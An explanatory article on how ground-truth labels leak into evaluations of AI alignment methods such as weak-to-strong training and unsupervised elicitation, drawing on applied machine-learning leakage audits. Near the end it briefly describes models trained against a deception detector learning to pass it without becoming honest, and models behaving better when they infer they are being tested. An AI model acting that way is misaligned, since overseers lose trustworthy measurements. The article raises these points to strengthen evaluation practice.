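# Information leakage in evaluations of AI alignment methods

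## What an alignment evaluation withholds, and what leakage means

AI alignment is the field that tries to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend. In much of its experimental work, researchers propose a method, such as a way of training a language model to answer truthfully, and measure how well it works. To score the method, they need ground-truth labels, which are the answers they treat as correct. In many experiments the method itself should not use these labels, because it is meant for tasks where nobody can supply them. Leakage occurs when any step of building or choosing a method uses information that the method is said not to have or would not have in real use. A score obtained with leakage usually overstates how well the method would work in real use.

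### Why researchers simulate a shortage of labels

Developers steer today's language models largely by having people rate the models' outputs and using training to reinforce the outputs rated highly. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov et al., 2023) points out that if a model writes a million lines of complicated code, a human rater cannot reliably tell whether the code follows the user's instructions or is safe to run. Researchers want to have training methods ready for such tasks, but they cannot test the methods on them because nobody could reliably tell whether a method had worked. They instead use tasks that people can grade, withhold the grades from the method, and use them only to score the result.

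*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes one version of this design, based on a 2021 proposal by Cotra called sandwiching. Researchers pick a task on which a model is more capable than ordinary people but less capable than experts. Non-experts then try to get reliable answers from the model without any help from the experts, including existing written materials, and the experts judge the result at the end. The aim is to find a technique that non-experts can apply correctly on the first attempt, with no feedback from anyone who knows the answers. In their own experiment, Bowman and colleagues relaxed the design by using the existing answer keys of two question sets in place of the experts.

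Burns and colleagues replaced the human with a weak model. They fine-tuned a small model on correct labels, used its imperfect predictions to train a much larger model, and compared the result with the same large model trained on correct labels. Unsupervised elicitation, which means getting a model to give its best answers without external labels, removes the weak model too. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) introduced one such method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM). It searches for a set of labels that are logically consistent and that the model can predict from one another, then fine-tunes the model on them. On tests of common misconceptions and school mathematics, ICM matched training on the correct labels.

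These results bear on the hard tasks only by analogy. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) explains that its researchers chose weak-to-strong training for their automated research experiment because it has a single objective score, which most alignment problems lack. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) says it is unclear whether existing proposals for improving human oversight would work on the loosely defined research tasks that matter most. The analogy is even weaker if an experiment leaks the information it was supposed to withhold.

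### Labels that sit next to the experiment

When researchers simulate a shortage of labels, the labels still exist, unlike in a real shortage. They are in a column of the same file or can be reached by running a scoring script, and the researchers look at scores throughout the project. The claim that a method works "without labels" is therefore about what the researchers did as well as about the algorithm.

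Burns and colleagues report in a footnote that they scored their methods against the ground truth many times while improving them. As a safeguard, they held out their largest model, GPT-4, and about half of their language tasks for the whole project. Wen, Qiu and colleagues describe a clearer case in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, which Anthropic's account summarises. They had nine AI agents invent weak-to-strong training methods and removed every training and test label from the agents' working environment. The agents could, however, submit predictions to a remote server as often as they liked and receive a score computed from the hidden labels. Through these scores, the labels influenced which ideas the agents kept.

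### A small example

Suppose a team has 1,000 statements such as "The Danube flows through Vienna", each with a label, true or false. The team wants a classifier that uses a language model to sort true statements from false ones. It splits the statements into three parts:

- 600 statements form the training set, from which the classifier learns.
- 200 form the validation set, which the team uses to choose between versions of the classifier.
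- 200 form the test set, which the team keeps for the final score and which should influence no choice.

Training produces ten checkpoints, which are copies of the classifier saved at different times. Choosing a checkpoint, prompt, random seed or hyperparameter by comparing scores is model selection. A hyperparameter is a setting fixed before training, such as the learning rate.

A test score means little alone, so the team compares it with a baseline and a ceiling. The baseline is a simple method, such as asking the language model directly whether each statement is true. Suppose it gets 65% of the test statements right, while the ceiling, a classifier that openly uses the correct labels, gets 90%. If the team's new method, described as unsupervised, gets 85%, it appears to close most of the gap between them without anyone having labelled a statement. Whether that is true depends on how the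 team arrived at that version of the method.

### Leakage depends on the claim

The term *leakage* comes from data mining. *Leakage in data mining* (2012) defines it as introducing information about the target "that should not be legitimately available to mine from", and uses an explicit statement of the modelling goal to determine what is legitimate. Kapoor and Narayanan (2022), in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, likewise tie leakage to the scientific claim that a model's performance is meant to support. They add that research is more exposed to leakage than a prediction contest, because a researcher usually has the entire dataset while building the model, whereas in a contest a third party holds the test data until the end.

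The same act can therefore be proper in one experiment and leakage in another. In the example with 1,000 statements, it depends on what the team says about its classifier:

| What the team claims | Labels it may use | What would be leakage |
|---|---|---|
| "This is the supervised ceiling" | Training and validation | Choosing a checkpoint by test accuracy |
| "Trained without labels, tuned on 200 labelled statements" | Validation only | Training on labels, or choosing by test accuracy |
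| "Fully unsupervised" | None | Any choice that depends on a label, including choosing a checkpoint by validation accuracy |

Choosing a checkpoint by validation accuracy is good practice in ordinary machine learning, which is probably why researchers so easily do it in unsupervised work too. A researcher can keep the test set properly separate and still use validation labels that a claim to be unsupervised rules out.

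Some evaluations withhold more than labels. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, by Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), the methods also had no information during training about what share of the examples was true or which misleading features the data contained. Only the ceilings had access to such facts. But the researchers still had to decide which end of the scale meant "true" for their probes (small classifiers that read a property from a model's internal activations). For the methods they call completely unsupervised, they picked the direction with the higher AUROC, the probability that a random true example scores above a random false one. Computing AUROC requires labels, so this choice supplies one bit of information that a user without labels would have to get elsewhere. Canavan and colleagues disclose this.

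### The test by changing the labels

The idea of "using the labels" has an exact form. Let *A* be the whole procedure that ends in a set of predictions, *X* the statements together with everything else that the claim allows, *y* the withheld labels, and *r* the random seeds. The procedure does not use the withheld labels if

*A*(*X*, *y*, *r*) = *A*(*X*, *y′*, *r*) for every other set of labels *y′*.

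A procedure is label-free if changing the labels while holding everything else fixed cannot change its predictions. Suppose a team trains a classifier without labels, then keeps checkpoint seven because it has the best validation accuracy. If 30 of the 200 validation labels had been different, the team might have kept checkpoint four, which would have made different predictions on the test set. The procedure therefore uses the labels, even though training did not. Always keeping the last checkpoint meets this condition. The score still depends on the test labels. Reversing all 200 would lower a label-free classifier's accuracy from 85% to 15% without changing its predictions.

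What belongs in *X* again depends on the claim. In the experiments of Burns and colleagues, the weak teacher that produces the labels was itself trained on correct labels. Since the claim is about learning from a weak teacher, the teacher's labels are allowed and stay fixed when the other labels change.

Privacy research has a graded version of the same condition. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Does Label Differential Privacy Prevent Label Inference Attacks?*, study training algorithms whose output must not depend much on any one person's label. Let *D* and *D′* be two datasets that differ in one label, and *M* a randomised training algorithm. *M* satisfies label differential privacy at level ε if, for every set *S* of possible outputs,

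P(*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*) ≤ e^ε · P(*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*).

At ε = 0 the two probabilities must be equal, and changing the labels one at a time shows that the output is independent of all of them. For small positive ε, the labels can influence the output slightly. Wu and colleagues prove that access to the output improves an attacker's guesses of the training labels by at most 1 − 2/(1 + e^ε) over the best guesses possible from the inputs alone, or about 0.05 at ε = 0.1.

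Wu and colleagues also show that a method can predict labels well without access to them. At ε = 0.1, one algorithm classified 20.8% of handwritten digits correctly when it learned from the heavily protected labels alone, and 97.0% when it also had a prior learned from data of the same domain. The accuracy came almost entirely from the prior. A language model likewise brings a great deal of knowledge from its pretraining, so a score alone, whether high or modest, does not show whether there was leakage.

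The condition can miss leakage because it holds *X* fixed, and *X* may already contain the answer. Kapoor and Narayanan cite a study that predicted hypertension from data that included whether the patient took drugs for hypertension. Changing the test labels while keeping the drug column the same would not change any prediction, but the study still leaked, because a doctor seeing a new patient would not have that column. To support a claim that a method works without labels, its predictions must not change when the withheld labels do, and its inputs must be available in real use.

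### Human choices are part of the procedure

*A* stands for everything that led to the predictions, including people's decisions. Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, make this point about statistical tests, writing T for the test, y for the data and φ for the analyst's choices, such as which cases to exclude. An analyst who fixes the choices beforehand computes T(y; φ). One who runs many tests and reports the best is fishing. The case in between is an analyst who runs a single test but would have run a different one had the data looked different, and they write this as T(y; φ(y)). Gelman and Loken think this case is common and that researchers overlook it because they correctly say they didn't fish and assume that is enough.

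The middle case also applies here. Suppose the team tries one prompt, sees 84% on the validation set and stops, but would have rewritten the prompt if it had seen 55%. The final predictions then depend on the labels, even though the team never compared two prompts.

Published work contains many such choices, often made for good reasons. Bowman and colleagues excluded one of the five participants on each task because that person, working without the model, scored far above the other four (84% against 57% on one task, 89% against 49% on the other). The exclusion makes sense because the study was designed for non-experts, but the team needed the answer key to make it. Wen and colleagues were careful when the ICM results looked "too good to be true": they reran the method on several datasets and on a copy of the data with the labels removed, and a co-author replicated the findings with separate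 code. Removing the labels rules out accidental training on them, but it doesn't rule out their influence through settings chosen earlier. For example, the search starts from about eight randomly labelled examples, a number the team chose because larger and smaller ones did worse in its trials.

Hager, Zeng and Andrews (2026), in *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models*, kept more strictly to the limits they set on available data. They assumed that only easy labelled questions are available, and trained probes to estimate how likely a model's answer is to be correct. They chose the settings whose probe gave the most varied confidence estimates on the easy questions. They used over a thousand hard validation questions to show that this rule tracks real performance, but selected the final models without them because "this knowledge would not be available in our actual setting".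 By Gelman and Loken's standard, one could still ask whether they would have kept the rule if it had failed that check. Even so, their choices depended much less on the hard questions than if they had selected every model by its score on them.

### Chance, shifted data and poor measures

A score can fail to carry over for reasons other than leakage, such as chance. A classifier that is right 80% of the time will usually score between 74% and 86% on a random set of 200 statements. A larger test set narrows this range, but a label hidden in the inputs inflates the score just as much on 200,000 statements as on 200. Chance and leakage both contribute to the score when researchers use the test labels to pick the version that happened to score well by luck.

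The data may also differ between the test and real use. Canavan and colleagues added a remark to mathematics problems saying that some character agreed with one of the two proposed solutions, chosen at random. The accuracy of most methods fell by more than ten percentage points. Even if a method used no labels on the original problems, its results there could be misleading about how it handles data like these. Canavan and colleagues warn that such failures could go unnoticed where no labels exist. Kapoor and Narayanan include a test set from the wrong population among their eight types of leakage. But under the label-changing condition it is a separate fault, and blocking access to the labels does not fix it.

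Finally, the measure may be bad. If 900 of the 1,000 statements are true, a classifier that answers "true" every time is 90% accurate without having learned anything. Its AUROC is 0.5, the same as chance.

### The routes

Researchers can leak withheld information into a method by using the labels to choose checkpoints and settings, or by using test labels to fix the sign, layer or threshold of a probe. The way they built the dataset can also make the labels recoverable from the inputs. Scoring repeatedly on one test set gradually reveals its labels. A model may be graded by the same detector or judge that helped train it. The training data may also contain the test items, close copies of them, or enough information about the test for a model to recognise it.

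## Leakage in applied machine learning: the types and the audits that found them

Most of these routes also occur in ordinary machine learning, where researchers train models to predict diseases, wars or software faults. Other researchers have reviewed hundreds of such papers and, in some cases, rerun the analyses with the leak removed. They have named the kinds of leakage and shown how much each can change a result.

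### Separating learning from prediction

The definition of leakage above comes from *Leakage in data mining*, a 2012 paper by Kaufman, Rosset, Perlich and Stitelman that draws on their industry projects and on disputes over several public prediction contests. Perlich and Rosset had won a contest on the early detection of breast cancer, the KDD Cup 2008. *Breast Cancer Identification*, by Perlich, Melville and colleagues, lists predictive information in the patient identifier among the most important components of their entry. An identifier should have nothing to do with cancer, but it can become informative if, say, clinics with different shares of cancer patients number their patients in different ranges. A model that relies on this may win a contest but will be of little use at a new clinic.

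To avoid leakage, Kaufman and colleagues recommend careful management of the data followed by what they call a learn-predict separation. In the usual case of a training set and a test set, the researcher learns everything from the training set alone, including the model, the averages used to fill in missing values, and the choice of which variables to keep. The researcher then freezes these and applies them to the test cases. If *L* is the whole learning procedure and *D* the training data, *L* produces a function *f* = *L*(*D*), and the prediction for a test case *x* is *f*(*x*). Neither the test labels nor the other test cases may enter *L*.

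This separation does not help if the data arrive with an illegitimate column, as with the patient identifier. Kaufman and colleagues therefore also describe ways to detect leakage when the modeller had no control over data collection.

### Eight types of leakage

*Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023), the journal version of a 2022 preprint, sorts leakage into eight types. Four are failures to separate training data from test data, one concerns the variables a model uses, and three concern a mismatch between the test set and the population the claim is about.

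The simplest error is to have no test set. The researcher trains and scores a model on the same data, so a model that has only memorised the data looks accurate. Bouwmeester and colleagues, whose 2012 review is in the survey, found this error in 27 of 71 medical prediction papers.

Joint preprocessing means preparing the training and test data together. A researcher may fill in missing values using the whole dataset, or oversample a rare class by adding copies or synthetic variants of its cases. If the researcher oversamples before splitting the data, versions of the same case can end up in both the training and test sets. Blagus and Lusa found six bioinformatics papers with errors of this type.

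Joint feature selection means using the whole dataset to decide which variables to give the model. Suppose a researcher has 100 patients and 10,000 gene measurements that are all irrelevant to a disease. By chance, the correlation between any one measurement and the disease will vary around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.1, and the largest of the 10,000 correlations is likely to be about 0.4. If the researcher picks the best measurements using all the patients, the correlations will hold in the test set too, because the test patients helped produce them, but they will disappear in new patients. A review of 41 genomics papers found joint feature selection in 23.

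Duplicates across the training and test sets let a model score well by memorizing cases. The title of one toxicology paper said that machine learning outperformed the reproducibility of animal tests. Alves and colleagues later pointed out that the paper's data contained such duplicates.

Illegitimate features are variables that would not be available in real use or that more or less restate the answer, like the blood pressure drugs in the hypertension study. *REFORMS* (2023), a set of reporting standards, gives the example of a commercial tool that used antibiotics to predict sepsis, which doctors treat with antibiotics. Deciding which variables are legitimate takes knowledge of the subject, so Kapoor and Narayanan do not divide this type further. Some cases are hard to judge. Clinicians diagnose autism by observing behaviour, so questionnaire answers about a person's behaviour may come close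 to restating the diagnosis. According to *A Reproducible Benchmark for Leakage-Resistant Machine Learning on Multi-Site Brain Connectivity Graphs*, studies that add questionnaire answers to brain scans report accuracies of 95 to 100%. The best entries in a blind challenge reached an AUROC of about 0.80, and 0.72 at a further site, though accuracy and AUROC are not directly comparable.

Temporal leakage occurs when a model meant to predict the future is trained on data from after its test cases. Tu and colleagues found such errors in 11 of 58 software engineering papers that used records from issue trackers, the databases where developers log faults.

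Training and test samples can also depend on each other without being duplicates, which is harder to notice. Oner and colleagues examined a study that predicted gene mutations from images of tissue. The claim was about new patients, but different images of the same patient were in both the training and the test set, so the model could do well by recognising patients. The same split would be fine if the claim were about further images of known patients. Keeping all the data from each patient in the same set fixes this problem, but Kapoor and Narayanan note that there is no general remedy, because researchers often do not know which samples depend on each other.

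The last type is sampling bias, in which the test set comes from the wrong population. Bone and colleagues criticised an autism study that left out borderline cases. Those are often the hardest to diagnose, so the model was probably more accurate on the remaining cases than it would be in a clinic.

Kapoor and Narayanan define leakage as a spurious relationship between the inputs and the outcome that arises from how researchers collected, sampled or prepared the data. They acknowledge that earlier work did not count sampling bias as leakage, but they include it because it also leads to overestimates. Their counts of affected papers are based on this broader definition.

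### How the survey counted papers

Kapoor and Narayanan collected reviews in which researchers had documented errors in their own fields. They searched for papers with leakage themselves only in one case study. Because fields use different names for the same mistakes, a systematic search was impractical, and they present their total as a lower bound. Most of the reviews also relied on the text of the papers and did not check the code, which might contain further errors.

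The total has changed over time:

| Version | Reviews | Fields | Affected papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preprint, 2022 | 20 | 17 | 329 |
| Journal article, 2023 | 22 | 17 | 294 |
| Running list, May 2024 | 41 | 30 | 648 |

The journal article includes more reviews than the preprint but fewer papers, 294 rather than 329. Kapoor and Narayanan do not explain the drop, but the individual entries account for it exactly. The preprint included all 62 papers in a review of COVID-19 imaging and all 30 in a review of computer security. The running list includes only 16 and 22, perhaps because the others had faults other than leakage, and this removes 54 papers. Two added reviews of neuroimaging contribute 19, and 329 − 54 + 19 = 294. The number of fields stayed at 17 because neuroimaging was already among them.

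These totals don't measure what share of machine learning papers leak. Kapoor and Narayanan's running list includes only reviews that found errors, and many of its entries don't state how many papers the reviewers examined. Among the entries that do, the share of papers with faults varies widely. A review of legal prediction found faults in 156 of 171 papers, while one medical review found them in 3 of 15. Those 156 papers make up about a quarter of the list's total. The survey does show that the same few mistakes get past peer review in many unrelated fields.

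### The civil war audit

Most of the reviews identify errors without establishing whether the papers' conclusions still hold after the errors are fixed. Kapoor and Narayanan checked this for one field, civil war prediction. Political scientists had long used logistic regression, a simple model that gives each variable one weight. Several recent papers reported that more complex models did far better. These models included random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, and AdaBoost, which trains a series of simple classifiers that each focus on the errors of the earlier ones.

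Kapoor and Narayanan found 124 candidate papers from January 2016 to May 2021. Fifteen of them focused on predicting civil war and tested their models on separate data, and 12 of those shared their complete code and data. The audit found errors in four of the 12. These four were the only ones that claimed complex models outperformed logistic regression, and all four were published in leading political science journals.

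Muchlinski and colleagues (2016) filled in the missing values of their training and test data together. More than 95% of the values in the test set were missing, which they did not report, and 70 of the 90 variables had no test values. The procedure also used the outcome, war or peace, as an input, so it gave each test case values typical of training cases with the same outcome.

The effect is visible in the share of agricultural exports in a country's economy, the variable that mattered most to the random forest. Its values for war and peace overlapped considerably in the original data, but the filled-in values fell into completely separate ranges. The leak favoured the more complex model because a random forest can learn that peace goes with one narrow range, while logistic regression's predicted risk only rises or only falls as a variable increases.

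This procedure fails the label-changing condition from the previous section. Reversing the test labels would have changed the filled-in values and therefore the predictions, even though the forest never trained on a test label.

Kapoor and Narayanan reproduced the mechanism in a simulation with a single variable. They drew its values from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, centred on 0 for peace and 1 for war. No classifier can average more than about 69% accuracy at telling the two apart. They then deleted a growing share of the values and filled in the missing ones using the training and test data together. The measured accuracy of a random forest rose as more values were deleted, even though the data contained less real information.

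Two of the other papers, Colaresi and Mahmood (2017) and Wang (2019), had the same problem because they reused training data in which Muchlinski and colleagues had already filled in the missing values, about 17% of the original data, and split it into training and test sets afterwards. Wang's paper was a published critique of the 2016 study, but neither it nor a second critique identified the error, which also remained in the code that Muchlinski and colleagues revised in response.

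The fourth paper, by Aaron Kaufman (not the Kaufman of the 2012 definition), Kraft and Sen (2019), used illegitimate features, of which the audit lists 17. Some recorded the start of a war under another definition. One gave the duration of the war and was blank unless a war had begun. Others, such as population and income per head, were legitimate in principle, but a war in the same year could have changed them. The correction replaced this last group with values from an earlier year and removed the rest.

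The table compares the best complex model with the best logistic regression in each paper. The scores are AUROC, except for accuracy in the last row.

| Paper | Complex model, reported | Complex model, corrected | Logistic regression, reported | Logistic regression, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muchlinski and colleagues | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.90 | 0.68 |
| Colaresi and Mahmood | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
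| Wang | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Kaufman, Kraft and Sen | 0.990 | 0.974 | 0.987 | 0.972 |

After correction, an advantage over logistic regression of more than a few thousandths remained only in Wang's paper, where it fell from 0.14 to 0.01. The test that produced this remaining advantage mixed earlier and later years. When Kapoor and Narayanan trained the models on the years before 1988 and tested them on the rest, logistic regression did better, scoring 0.80 against 0.77. For the paper by Kaufman, Kraft and Sen, predicting that each country would repeat the previous year's outcome was 97.5% accurate, at least as good as any of the models. The original paper had compared its models with a weaker rule, always predicting peace, which was 86.1% accurate.

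The audit removes the evidence for the complex models' advantage, but it does not prove that logistic regression is better. Muchlinski and colleagues' test set contained only 19 outbreaks of war, too few to conclude much from the gap between 0.64 and 0.68. Nine of the 12 papers gave no significance test or measure of uncertainty for their comparisons. One of the papers without a leak reported an AUROC of 0.85 from a test set with 11 outbreaks, for which Kapoor and Narayanan calculated a 95% confidence interval of 0.66 to 0.95.

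It also shows that a leak can distort a comparison even when every model receives the same leaky data. In these papers, the leak mostly raised the scores of the models flexible enough to exploit it, rather than raising all scores equally and cancelling out, as researchers sometimes assume. Alignment papers usually make comparative claims too, such as that a new method beats a baseline, so a leak shared by both methods can still distort the comparison.

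### How much each type changes the score

The audit covers a few severe cases. To compare types of leakage under the same conditions, researchers have to add them deliberately to a clean analysis. *Data leakage inflates prediction performance in connectome-based machine learning models* (Rosenblatt, Tejavibulya et al., 2024) did this with maps of the connections in people's brains. It used four datasets to predict people's age, attention problems, and scores on a matrix reasoning test, and measured performance by the correlation between predicted and actual values.

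These are the results for one of the datasets, with about 400 to 600 people. The first row gives the correlation without leakage, and the other rows give the change from that value.

| Analysis | Age | Matrix reasoning | Attention problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| No leakage | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.01 |
| Feature selection on all the data | +0.03 | +0.17 | +0.47 |
| Duplicates of 20% of the participants | +0.04 | +0.14 | +0.28 |
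| Family members in both training and test sets | 0.00 | 0.00 | +0.02 |
| Correction for scanning site on all the data | −0.01 to 0 | −0.01 to 0 | −0.01 to 0 |
| Removal of the influence of other variables on all the data | −0.02 | −0.09 | −0.06 |

With joint feature selection, a model that could not predict attention problems at all reached a correlation of 0.48. The same mistake hardly affected the prediction of age, which already worked well. Leakage therefore inflated performance most where the model had the least real predictive ability. This matters for alignment research because evaluations need to expose methods that do not work.

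Other leaks had little effect or lowered the score. Splitting families between the training and test data had almost no effect in the full dataset, where most participants had no relative in the study. In a sample made up only of twins, it raised the correlations by 0.02 to 0.04. Using regression to remove the influence of other variables from the training and test data together made the results slightly worse. Leakage can therefore lead an analysis to underestimate a method's performance, although only this form did so consistently across the four datasets.

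The effects were also less predictable in small samples. With 100 people, letting family members cross the split changed the correlation for matrix reasoning by anything from −0.34 to +0.25 in one dataset, depending on which people the sample contained. With 400 people, the range was −0.12 to +0.13. A leak whose average effect is close to zero can therefore still distort the result of a single small study. Leakage can also change a model's weights while barely changing its score, so researchers who interpret the weights could draw wrong conclusions. Rosenblatt and colleagues compared the weights that their leaky and clean models gave to each brain connection. The median correlation between the two sets of weights ranged from 0.79 to 0.94 when family members were on both sides of the split, and from 0.39 to 0.72 with joint feature selection.

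*Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* (Sharma, 2026) found a similar ordering outside neuroscience. Sharma compared clean and leaky versions of the same analysis 600 times, using eight datasets and three kinds of model. Selecting features on all the data raised the AUROC by an average of 1.9 percentage points, and copying a fifth of the test cases into the training set raised it by 1.5. The largest increase, 2.4 points, came from target encoding, which replaces a category such as a postcode with the average outcome of the cases in it. Using all the data to rescale the variables, or to fill gaps with each variable's median, had almost no effect on average.

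Target encoding shows why some leaks are larger than others. Sharma used a category unrelated to the outcome. If a category contains *c* cases and the average label includes the test cases, each test case's label makes up about 1/*c* of its own input. The leak inflated the score of logistic regression by 5.9 points with about two cases per category and by 0.6 points with 50. The size of a leak also depended on the kind of model, as duplicates raised the score of random forests by 2.6 points and that of logistic regression by 0.7.

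Sharma's result for filling gaps is compatible with the civil war audit, where the same type of leakage invalidated the main finding, because the gaps differed in size and were filled differently. Sharma deleted 20% of the values at random and filled the gaps without using the outcome, whereas Muchlinski and colleagues used the outcome to fill a test set that was almost entirely empty. A leak's type is a poor guide to its severity. A better guide is whether, and how strongly, the test labels could influence the model or its inputs. Across the studies, leaks involving labels or repeated cases tend to do the most harm. The exact figures probably do not carry over to language models, which neither study tested.

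### The types in an alignment experiment

Alignment experiments can contain all eight types, though they often look different. The inputs are texts or a model's internal activations instead of columns in a table. A language model's training data also include its pretraining corpus, which outside researchers often cannot inspect, so they may be unable to check for duplicates. Whether a step counts as leakage still depends on the claim. Rescaling activations using unlabelled test statements is a leak if the method is supposed to judge each new statement alone, but not if it is supposed to sort a whole batch of statements.

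The taxonomy has no category for a detector that researchers use both to train a model and to evaluate it. In the civil war data, scholars had recorded whether a war broke out, and no prediction could change that record. Alignment researchers often measure outcomes with another model, such as a deception detector. If they train a model to avoid setting off the detector and then score it with the same detector, the model may have become better at passing the detector without becoming more honest. This can happen even if the experiment uses no ground-truth labels.

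It also does not cover models that recognise the test. Unlike a random forest, a language model may infer from a task's wording that it is being evaluated, and behave better than it would in real use. Changing the test labels would not change its answers, so the label-changing condition does not detect this problem either. The last two rows of the table add these forms.

| Type | Example in applied machine learning | Form in an alignment experiment |
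|---|---|---|
| No test set | Scoring a medical model on the patients it learned from | Reporting a method's accuracy on the same labelled examples that the team used to choose its checkpoint or prompt, or scoring so many versions on the test set that it becomes a validation set |
| Joint preprocessing | Filling gaps in the training and test data together | Balancing true and false statements, or rescaling activations, before setting the test set aside |
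| Joint feature selection | Choosing genes by their correlation with a disease in all patients | Choosing the layer, sign or threshold of a probe by its test score |
| Duplicates | The same chemical in the training and test sets | Test questions, or close copies of them, in a model's training data |
| Illegitimate features | Blood pressure drugs as a predictor of hypertension | A trace of how the team built the dataset, such as the length of an answer, that gives away the label |
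| Temporal leakage | Later records of software faults in the training data for earlier ones | Asking a model to forecast events that its training data already report |
| Dependence between samples | Images of one patient in both sets | Rewordings of one statement or scenario in both sets |
| Test set from the wrong population | Leaving out borderline cases of autism | Testing on questions that people can grade to support a claim about questions that they cannot |
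| Detector reused as yardstick | Not in the taxonomy | Training a model against a detector or judge and reporting the score from the same one |
| Model that recognises the test | Not in the taxonomy | Measuring behaviour that the model shows only when it infers that it is in an evaluation |

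## Choosing checkpoints and settings with ground-truth labels

As the example with ten checkpoints showed, a team can train a model without ground-truth labels and still use them to choose which version to keep. *Don't stop me now* (2026) describes two common ways to pick a checkpoint. In post-hoc selection, training runs for a fixed number of epochs (passes through the training data), and the researcher keeps the checkpoint with the best validation score. In early stopping with patience, training ends when the score has not improved for a set time, and the researcher keeps the best checkpoint so far. In ordinary machine learning, the validation score is computed from correct labels.

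A separate test set does not remove this influence. Let *a*(*k*) be the true accuracy of checkpoint *k*, and let *s*(*k*) = *a*(*k*) + *e*(*k*) be its measured accuracy on labelled validation data, where *e*(*k*) is chance error. The team keeps the checkpoint with the highest *s*, which we call "best". Its *s* is probably higher than its true accuracy, because this choice favours checkpoints with positive *e*. Scoring it on fresh test data removes that bias and gives, on average, *a*(best). But a user without labels cannot choose a checkpoint this way, and one who always keeps the last checkpoint gets *a*(last). The difference *a*(best) − *a*(last) is leakage, and a larger test set does not reduce it.

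### Performance gap recovered

Weak-to-strong papers usually report performance gap recovered (PGR), a measure that Burns and colleagues introduced. It combines the test scores of the weak teacher, the strong student and the strong model trained on correct labels, which serves as the ceiling.

PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

A PGR of 0 means the student is no better than its teacher, and a PGR of 1, or 100%, means it matches the ceiling. PGR can also fall below 0 or rise above 1.

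Small leaks have a larger effect on PGR than on accuracy because PGR is divided by the gap between the teacher's accuracy and the ceiling. If choosing a checkpoint with labels adds *d* points to the student's accuracy, it adds *d* / (ceiling − teacher) to PGR. With a teacher at 60% and a ceiling at 80%, two points of accuracy are ten points of PGR. A student at 70% would have a PGR of 50%, but only 40% if two of its points came from the choice of checkpoint and were removed.

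The magnification grows as the teacher's accuracy gets closer to the ceiling. In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2026) trained the same strong model with two teachers on SciQ, a set of science questions, where the ceiling was 93.4%. One point of accuracy corresponded to 3.5 points of PGR with the weaker teacher, which scored 64.7%, and 10.4 points with the better teacher, which scored 83.8%. A leak that added the same amount of accuracy in both experiments would therefore look three times as large with the better teacher.

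PGR also credits a method with what the student could do before any training. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) report that a small teacher averaged 52.6% accuracy on several sets of general-knowledge questions. A larger student from the same family scored 77.3% before training and 85.2% after training on correct labels. By the formula above, the untrained student already has a PGR of 76%. Uzunoğlu and colleagues instead measure improvement from the untrained student's score, so the untrained student has a recovery of zero. This narrows the gap to 7.9 points, so each point of accuracy counts for almost 13 points of recovery.

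### Why the stopping point matters so much

In weak-to-strong training, some of the teacher's labels are wrong. A student that fitted them perfectly would repeat all the mistakes, and its PGR would be zero. Researchers hope the student learns the task before it learns the mistakes.

Burns and colleagues saw this pattern in reward modelling, where a model learns to predict which of two chatbot replies people prefer. When the student was only slightly larger than the teacher, its accuracy usually rose throughout training. When it was much larger, its accuracy often rose at first, then began to fall well before the end of the first epoch. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) derives a similar pattern for a simplified network with abundant data. At the right moment in training, the student fits every training example that the teacher labelled correctly and none that the teacher labelled wrongly.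 In the paper's experiments, accuracy often declined afterwards and levelled off near or below the teacher's, so the whole gain then depended on when training stopped. With less data, the paper found that early stopping was not strictly necessary.

Someone without correct labels can still stop early by choosing the checkpoint that agrees most often with the teacher on examples outside the training set. But agreement is an unreliable guide to accuracy. If the teacher is 60% accurate on true-or-false questions, this method would choose a student that copies all the teacher's answers over one that is always right, because the student that is always right agrees with the teacher only 60% of the time.

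### How much Burns and colleagues gained by cheating

Burns and colleagues measured how much they could have gained by using the correct labels to decide when to stop training. For each student model, they found the training step with the best accuracy on the ground-truth test labels. They compared the model at that step with the model at the end of training and, on language tasks, with a model stopped by its agreement with weak labels. They call stopping on ground truth "cheating" and write that it "does not constitute a valid method".

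| Task | Stopping on ground truth compared with | Points of PGR gained |
|---|---|---|
| Language tasks | End of training | About 15 |
| Language tasks | Stopping on weak labels | About 10 |
| Language tasks, student much larger than teacher | Stopping on weak labels | About 15 |
| The same, with the confidence loss | Stopping on weak labels | About 5 |
| Reward modelling | End of training | About 5 |

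Ordinary training on reward modelling usually recovered only about 10% of the gap, so even a five-point gain would make the result look about 50% better. Burns and colleagues also tried first training the student to predict the conversation text, without the human preferences. Combined with stopping on ground truth, this raised PGR to 30–40%, comparable to their results on language tasks and chess. If they had presented this as a valid method, readers would have missed one of the study's main findings, that weak-to-strong training works poorly for reward modelling.

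Some of these gains are luck, because the same test labels were used to choose the stopping point and to compute the score. Burns and colleagues say in a footnote that their best accuracies may be slightly too high for this reason. They do not separate this luck from the real advantage of a better stopping point.

The two rows for large students show that the leak depends on the method. The confidence loss is a change to the training objective that rewards the student for trusting its own predictions:

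*L* = CE(*f*(*x*), (1 − α) · *f*_w(*x*) + α · *f̂*(*x*))

CE is cross-entropy, a standard measure of how far a prediction is from its target. On an example *x*, *f*(*x*) is the student's prediction, *f*_w(*x*) is the teacher's, and *f̂*(*x*) is the student's prediction rounded to 0 or 1. A larger α gives more weight to the student's rounded prediction. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, this loss raised the median PGR on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%.

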